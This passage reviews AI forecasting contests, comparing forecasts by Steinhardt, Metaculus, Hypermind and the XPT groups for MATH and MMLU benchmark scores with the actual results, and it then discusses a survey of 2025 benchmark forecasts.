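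A reader of Steinhardt's review asked how well the contest met the journalist James Surowiecki's conditions for wise crowds, which include diverse and independent opinions. The contest probably did poorly on independence, since participants could see the crowd's forecast before entering their own. But more independent opinions would have helped only if they were higher. In the invented example, adding a fourth person who forecasts 7% increases the spread but lowers the mean to 11.3%, which makes the crowd's error larger. Including Steinhardt's and Samotsvety's lower expectations would probably have had the same effect.

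## The 2023 forecasts and the results up to 2025

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after the first deadline, Steinhardt registered forecasts for the best MATH and MMLU scores by 30 June 2023. Both were fairly accurate. He made them with his students and then moved one forecast towards the Metaculus crowd's, so they weren't purely his own.

### How Steinhardt made his forecasts

The exercise took one hour-long meeting. The group listed considerations, looked up figures, made initial forecasts, discussed them and revised them. For MATH, they started with ways that someone might improve on Minerva's 50.3%, and Steinhardt estimated how much each might add:

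- Choosing among a model's many answers in a better way than majority vote: 8 points was easy to imagine, and 25 was possible. The smaller Minerva model had found a correct solution somewhere in its 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, about 25 points more than voting achieved.
- More training on mathematical text: about 5 points.
- Better ways of getting a model to reason step by step: 3 to 5 points, possibly 10.
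- Retraining the underlying model on more text for its size, as DeepMind had done with Chinchilla: about 4 points, if anyone paid for it.
- A larger model: a couple of points.

If a large company tried to improve on Minerva, he thought the median gain would be 21 points, for a score of 71%.

The MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release. At that rate, it would reach 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped early and then slowed down, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which also gave 71%.

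Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would publish anything relevant. He counted six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. He estimated 1.1 major papers a year on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. Both kinds of work would have to be absent for progress to stop, but he thought the two were probably correlated, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

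He combined all this intuitively to get a median of 71%. The Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, so he raised his to 73%. He gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on trends. The record was 67.5%, but Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the benchmark. A model that combined their strengths would score about 74.2%. He started from this figure rather than the record and added 10.8 points for a year of progress at three quarters of the past rate, which gave 85%. A more cautious count of likely improvements gave 79%. His final median was 82%, which he didn't adjust because it was close to the Metaculus crowd's.

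The choice of starting point mattered a lot here. The same trend applied to the actual record gives only 78.3%.

### The results for June 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a record 69.6% on MATH. GPT-4 set the MMLU record at 86.4%. The table compares these results with the medians from July 2022, the crowd's original medians from 2021 and a forecast of no change.

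| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH median | Result minus forecast | MMLU median | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 points | 82% | +4.4 points |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 points | about 82% | about +4 points |
| Hypermind crowd, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 points | 72.5% | +13.9 points |
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 21% | about +49 points | 63.4% | +23.0 points |
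| No change from June 2022 | 50.3% | +19.3 points | 67.5% | +18.9 points |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had moved his forecast towards the Metaculus crowd's, which made it slightly less accurate, since his original MATH median of 71% was only 1.4 points too high.

Hypermind's participants had the most information, because they could keep forecasting until 14 August. By then Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU median too low, pointing out that it was below what Minerva and Chinchilla could already achieve in combination. Steinhardt's review charts their August curves without giving the medians, so the table uses July's. He wrote that the MMLU result was still far outside their distribution. In October 2022, two months after forecasting closed, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, already above the July median.

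On MATH, however, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had scored better than he had. A forecaster whose median is further from the result can still get a better log score if their curve is narrower and the result falls inside it. Steinhardt's forecast had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. If Hypermind's curve was centred on 64.1% with a standard deviation of 8, its log score would have been about −3.2, against −3.6 for his.

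### Whether Steinhardt was right for the right reasons

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check it as well as the numbers. He guessed that GPT-4's size and more efficient training accounted for about 9 points of the gain on MATH, and its larger supply of training text for another 2. He credited 8 points to OpenAI's training the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer, which OpenAI had done only to tidy up the format of the model's answers. He subtracted a point because OpenAI had used much less mathematical text than Google had for Minerva.

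These guesses add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. They are hard to verify because OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. The 8-point guess is based on another paper, in which similar training raised a model's score on easier mathematics problems from 74% to 82%.

Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great". He had listed most of the right factors but forgotten that new models usually train on more data and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. On MMLU he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models. His MATH forecast still looks somewhat lucky. The improvement he had thought most promising, a better way of choosing among answers, added nothing to the official score.

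### Which MATH scores counted

Lightman and colleagues scored about 10 points higher by training a second model to check solutions and using it to choose among answers. Steinhardt excluded this score because the training used data that the contest's rules didn't allow.

If the MATH result had been close to 80%, Steinhardt's median would have been about 7 points too low instead of 3 too high, and the result would still have been well inside his range. Hypermind's July median would have been about 16 points too low. In the example above, Hypermind's log score would have fallen to about −5.0, compared with −3.7 for Steinhardt. Hypermind's good performance on MATH therefore depended on an eligibility rule that had little to do with what AI systems could do.

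The dispute over GPT-4 with computer code didn't affect the 2023 result, because its score came out in August, but it did matter for the 2024 question. The clarification the objecting reader cited was only a comment on a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Steinhardt seems to have assumed that tools were allowed. In July 2022 he listed calculators among the likely improvements and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if an AI company published a paper on mathematics.

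The readers also disagreed about whether the distinction made sense. One argued that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain its own calculator. The objector replied that an exam that bans calculators doesn't ban mental arithmetic, but accepted calculators on MMLU because many of its source exams allow them. The objector had the better argument about what MATH was meant to measure, but forecasters can only be judged on the contest's rules, which didn't mention tools.

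### How far to trust Steinhardt's ranking

In his second review, Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He also described himself and Metaculus as well calibrated, but two results are too few to show that. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results land in the middle half of their distributions only a quarter of the time, and someone whose distributions were too wide would see it more often.

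The tie for first place arose partly because Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's and checked his MMLU forecast against it. He had also co-written both benchmarks and judged ambiguous results on MATH. There is no sign that either role changed a result, and the score he excluded was only one point closer to the Metaculus median than to his own.

The comparison should also use the forecasts from July 2022 rather than later ones. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* lists a median of 86.6% and a result of 86.4%, but OpenAI had announced GPT-4's score in March 2023, so forecasters could have come that close by the end of the question without any foresight.

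Metaculus looks less impressive on a larger sample of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from the tournament in which Lifland had placed 15th. On a log score where spreading probability evenly over the possible range earns zero, the crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Hypermind ran the same questions at the same time, which would allow a much better comparison of the two platforms than MATH and MMLU do, but Prieto looked only at Metaculus.

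Hypermind came last mainly because of its MMLU forecast. A reader wondered whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that participants had never updated. That might explain some of the MMLU error, since the 2021 median was already below the record. It seems less likely on MATH, because including 2021 entries centred near 21% would have made the forecast very wide, and Steinhardt described Hypermind's as narrow.

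One Hypermind participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, so they didn't answer the MMLU question. Another reader wished the participant had forecast anyway, for the sake of accuracy, but others pointed out that this would have broken an obligation to keep the score secret.

The XPT groups were the hardest to place, because they had forecast 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt instead asked how likely the Metaculus crowd of August 2023 thought it was that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

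| Group's 95th percentile for 2024 | Chance of a higher MATH score | Chance of a higher MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |

A well-calibrated group's 95th percentile should be exceeded only 5% of the time, so both groups looked overconfident, the superforecasters more so. But this method scores two of the contestants against the forecast of a third, Metaculus, which had an extra year of information. Steinhardt trusted Metaculus because it had done well on two questions in 2023. The XPT groups weren't independent of the contest either, since one participant cited its 2022 results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

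### MATH, MMLU and robustness after 2023

Steinhardt looked forward to another round of results in 2024, but there seems to be no published review of the contest for 2024 or 2025. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), copied from the contest, closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved that October.

A record can't fall, so the best MATH score in June 2024 was at least 69.6%, while the 2021 crowd's median forecast was 31%. For June 2025, the crowd's median was 52% and its range was about 40% to 60%, a forecast that had seemed very bold to Steinhardt in 2021. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the median was at least 42 points too low.

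The 2022 results, including Minerva's, removed most of the error from the Metaculus crowd's three-year forecasts. In July 2022 its median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 88%, about 7 points below the score AI systems had reached by January 2025. It expected 93% on MMLU, where leading models were scoring above 90% by 2025.

There seems to be no published comparison for adversarial CIFAR-10 after June 2022. Steinhardt's second review covered only MATH and MMLU. Only one of the four results for the contest's single robustness question has therefore been assessed, and the published reviews don't show whether the shortfall continued.

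Lifland's later results are also poorly documented. His *Personal forecasting retrospective* linked to updated forecasts for 2023 to 2025, but he doesn't seem to have published a follow-up or his later placings. One revision that can be checked is his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he moved from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so he was right to bring the date forward but should have moved it much further.

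### How the XPT forecasts turned out

The XPT's 2024 questions have now resolved, which allows a direct test of the two groups that Steinhardt could judge only by proxy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
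| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Steinhardt was right to put the experts ahead of the superforecasters. The experts assigned more than twice as much probability to the MATH outcome and more than three times as much to the MMLU outcome, but both groups underestimated progress.

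The experts' advantage disappears over a wider range of questions. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000.

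In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own field rather than better judgement of it, though the experts in the two fields were different people.

The XPT gives much broader evidence on crowds than the Hypermind contest. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference in accuracy between the groups. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even these medians beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy for such an algorithm because they were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

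### The survey for 2025

A later crowd came much closer on several benchmarks. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
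|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and found two likely causes. Some had called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising, much as Lifland had done with MATH. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Companies' choices about what to publish had also mattered with Minerva.

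The respondents had some advantages over the 2021 crowd. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and many worked in AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so fast progress was unlikely to shock them. About two thirds of the ranked respondents also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

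Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, and his forecasts can't be compared with this crowd's. Three of his colleagues placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on Cybench, but their worst benchmark forecasts were too high, on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and on RE-Bench for the other two. A forecaster who reviewed their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had also forecast benchmark scores somewhat too high, and AI companies' revenue much too low.
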